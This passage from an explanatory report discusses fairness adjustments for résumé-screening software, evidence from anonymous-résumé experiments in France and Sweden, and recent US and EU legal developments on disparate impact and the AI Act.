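A developer can also leave the model alone and change how its scores become decisions. Hardt, Price and Srebro, whose 2016 work Romanov and colleagues cite, proposed setting separate cut-offs for different groups so that equal shares of the qualified people in each group pass. These invented figures show the effect for one job:

| Cut-off | Qualified women who pass | Qualified men who pass | Unqualified women who pass | Unqualified men who pass |
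|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 points | 65% | 75% | 25% | 32% |
| 70 points | 50% | 65% | 15% | 22% |

With a cut-off of 70 for everyone, qualified men are 15 percentage points more likely to pass than qualified women. Lowering the women's cut-off to 65 closes that gap, but 25% of unqualified women then pass, compared with 22% of unqualified men. An employer could instead pass equal shares of women and men, but if a larger share of one gender's applicants is qualified, some decisions will be wrong however good the model is.

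Rankings need a different adjustment, because recruiters often read from the top of a list and stop. One rule sets a minimum number of women in the first k places, for every k. If 40% of the qualified applicants are women, the minimum is 0.4 × k, rounded down. Suppose the model puts women in places 4, 7, 8 and 10 of a list of ten. The top five then contain one woman, but the rule requires two. The program moves the woman in fourth place up to third and the woman in seventh place up to fifth. The man who was fifth drops to sixth and may lose an interview. The order within each gender stays the same.

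Both adjustments require the employer to know each applicant's gender, and so does checking whether they worked. Masking removes that information from the text, and guessing it back with a gender classifier is a poor substitute. Suppose half the applicants are women, and the classifier mislabels a share e of each gender. If its mistakes are unrelated to who passes,

measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap.

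The classifiers that Yang and colleagues trained on CVs with balanced occupations were wrong about one person in three. If those errors were unrelated to who passes the screening, a true gap of 15 points would look like a gap of 5. But the errors probably are related. A classifier will tend to mislabel women whose résumés resemble men's, and if the screening program favours such résumés, the measured gap could be too large instead.

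Employers can avoid this problem by asking applicants for their gender and storing the answers in a separate file that neither the recruiter nor the screening program can open. An auditor can later match the answers to the decisions.

Even with perfect gender data, small employers will struggle to measure the gap in pass rates between qualified women and qualified men. With 100 people in each group, a measured gap of 15 points has a margin of error of about 14 points. Employers also rarely find out which rejected applicants were qualified, so most can compare only the overall pass rates.

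### Anonymous résumés in France

The best-known field experiment on hiding applicants' identities had an unwelcome result. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Resumes* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated a programme run by the French public employment service. Firms chose whether to take part, and the researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to receive either ordinary résumés or anonymous ones. The anonymous résumés omitted the applicant's name, address, gender, age and other personal details but left the rest as the applicant had written it. J-PAL's *Discrimination à l'embauche et CV Anonymes, en France* reports that the experiment covered 598 vacancies and 1,268 candidates in eight *départements*.

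Anonymity made the firms less likely to interview and hire minority candidates, who included people from immigrant families and residents of deprived neighbourhoods. With ordinary résumés, about one in ten minority candidates got an interview, compared with one in eight of the others. With anonymous résumés, about one in 22 minority candidates got one, compared with one in six of the others. The gap therefore grew from about 2.5 percentage points to about 12.

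Behaghel and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that employers who volunteer for a trial of anonymous hiring are likely to be well disposed towards minority candidates already, and anonymity stops them from acting on it. A compulsory scheme would also reach employers who discriminate, so it could have the opposite effect.

The second explanation is that recruiters who knew a candidate belonged to a minority gave less weight to the weak points in the résumé. Unemployment is less damning in someone who has probably faced discrimination, or who grew up in an area with few jobs. Anonymous résumés hid the reason for leniency but still showed the unemployment. The invented applicants with career gaps lost out in the same way.

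For gender, by contrast, recruiters who saw ordinary résumés tended to favour candidates of their own gender, and anonymity seems to have removed that tendency. This comparison can use only vacancies that attracted both women and men, so it rests on less data than the main result. The result also suggests that averages can hide an effect of anonymity, because male recruiters' preference for men and female recruiters' preference for women partly cancel out.

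Blinding has helped women elsewhere. Some local government departments in Gothenburg, Sweden, adopted anonymous applications for certain jobs. Åslund and Skans (2012) compared these departments with others that did not, and found that anonymity raised the chances of an interview for both women and applicants of non-Western origin. Women also received more job offers, but the non-Western applicants did not. The departments were not chosen at random, so the evidence is weaker in that respect than the French experiment's.

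Blinding can also change who applies. In an experiment where candidates' earnings depended on whether recruiters would hire them, every résumé showed education, preferred field of study and a sample of coding test results, and some also showed gender and age. Women were significantly more willing to apply when the résumé omitted gender and age, while men were equally willing either way. Most studies of masked text start with a fixed set of applications, so they cannot detect this benefit.

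IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* concludes that anonymous applications are not a universal remedy. Whether hiding gender helps or hurts women depends largely on whether recruiters would have held it against them or made allowances for it. The same should be true of software. Most of the recent language models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women's names, so deleting names would probably remove a small advantage for women with those models.

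### Proxies in US law

The law also distinguishes between using gender and producing unequal results. In the United States, an employer who instructs a program to mark down the word "softball" to exclude women commits disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination. If the program learned to mark the word down by itself, the relevant doctrine is disparate impact, which covers neutral practices that disproportionately harm one group without sufficient business justification. According to JD Supra's *EEOC to Close All Pending Disparate Impact Investigations by September 30, 2025*, the Supreme Court first accepted the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991.

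Under Title VII, a rejected applicant must first show that a particular practice disadvantages women. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. A hospital hiring a children's nurse could easily defend a program that favours experience on a children's ward, but would find it much harder to defend one that penalises softball.

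The 1991 law also restricts the remedies by forbidding employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs by sex on employment-related tests. If a court treated a résumé score as such a test, separate cut-offs for women and men would be illegal, even if the employer introduced them to correct a bias. Romanov and colleagues designed their method with this kind of restriction in mind. Their classifier uses names only during training and then applies the same weights to everyone.

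Federal enforcement against disparate impact has largely stopped. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its offices in September 2025 to close every investigation based on disparate impact by the end of that month. A former Amazon delivery driver sued the agency for closing her case, in which she alleged that strict delivery quotas effectively denied drivers bathroom breaks.

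The government went further on 9 June 2026, when the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race. In the department's view, an employer need only show that a hiring practice is reasonable, useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. The applicant must prove that the specific practice caused the unequal outcome and identify an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. This burden is heavier than the wording of Title VII suggests, because the statute makes identifying an alternative one of two ways to win.

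The 1978 guidelines include a rule of thumb that if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's, the agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact. In the invented table of cut-offs, qualified women's pass rate at 70 points was 77% of qualified men's, which would fall below the four-fifths threshold if every applicant were qualified.

Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent its plan to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but it had not issued a final rule when that account appeared. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has already removed references to the guidelines from the rules for federal hiring.

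None of this repeals Title VII. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion leaves private lawsuits and state-law claims in place. The class action against Workday is a private suit, so employers who use screening software still face a legal risk. They may have less data to assess it with, because the EEOC (2026) has proposed to end the EEO-1 and five related reports, in which employers and other organisations give the demographic make-up of their workforce or membership. Those reports don't cover rejected applicants, so they can't directly show what a screening program did, but they help reveal which employers have few women in a given type of job.

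### Indirect discrimination and the EU AI Act

The European Union's equivalent of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. Directive 2006/54/EC, on equal treatment of women and men at work, prohibits apparently neutral criteria that would put people of one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the criteria have a legitimate aim and are an appropriate and necessary means to it. Intent doesn't matter, so an employer can't defend a program by arguing that it never received the applicant's gender.

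The EU AI Act adds duties for the companies that build and use such programs. Software that filters applications or evaluates candidates generally counts as high-risk, and its providers must examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. According to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment.

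The amendment also makes it easier to hold the data that a bias audit needs. European data protection law generally prohibits the processing of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin and health. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must also limit re-use, keep the data secure and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article extends the exception to deployers and to other AI systems and models. The final text keeps the test of strict necessity, as the EU's data protection authorities had urged in January 2026, according to the National Law Review.

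Gender is not a special category of data, so an employer who wants to compare pass rates for women and men needs only an ordinary legal basis for processing personal data, not Article 4a. The new article matters when an auditor wants to examine gender and ethnicity together, for instance to check whether a program treats Turkish women differently from German women. A comparison of all women with all men could miss that difference.
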